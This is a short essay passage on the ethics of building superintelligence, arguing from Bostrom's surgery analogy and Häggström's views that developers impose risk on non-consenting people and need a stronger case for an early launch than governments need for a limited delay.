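Bostrom doesn't discuss consent, which is another difference between building superintelligence and the surgery he compares it to. A heart patient decides for herself and risks only her own life, but a sick person who would accept a 20 percent risk from superintelligence can't take it without imposing it on her neighbours and their children. Häggström concedes that giving everyone a veto would amount to a ban, but he thinks developers should have the support of a solid majority of the world's population.

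A ban also denies a possible cure to people who would take the risk and have not agreed to wait. However, most people think that exposing someone to a serious risk of death needs more justification than failing to provide an uncertain cure. If they are right, developers need a stronger case for launching early than governments need for a limited delay. Irreversibility has little to do with this difference, because deaths from a launch and deaths during a delay are equally permanent.
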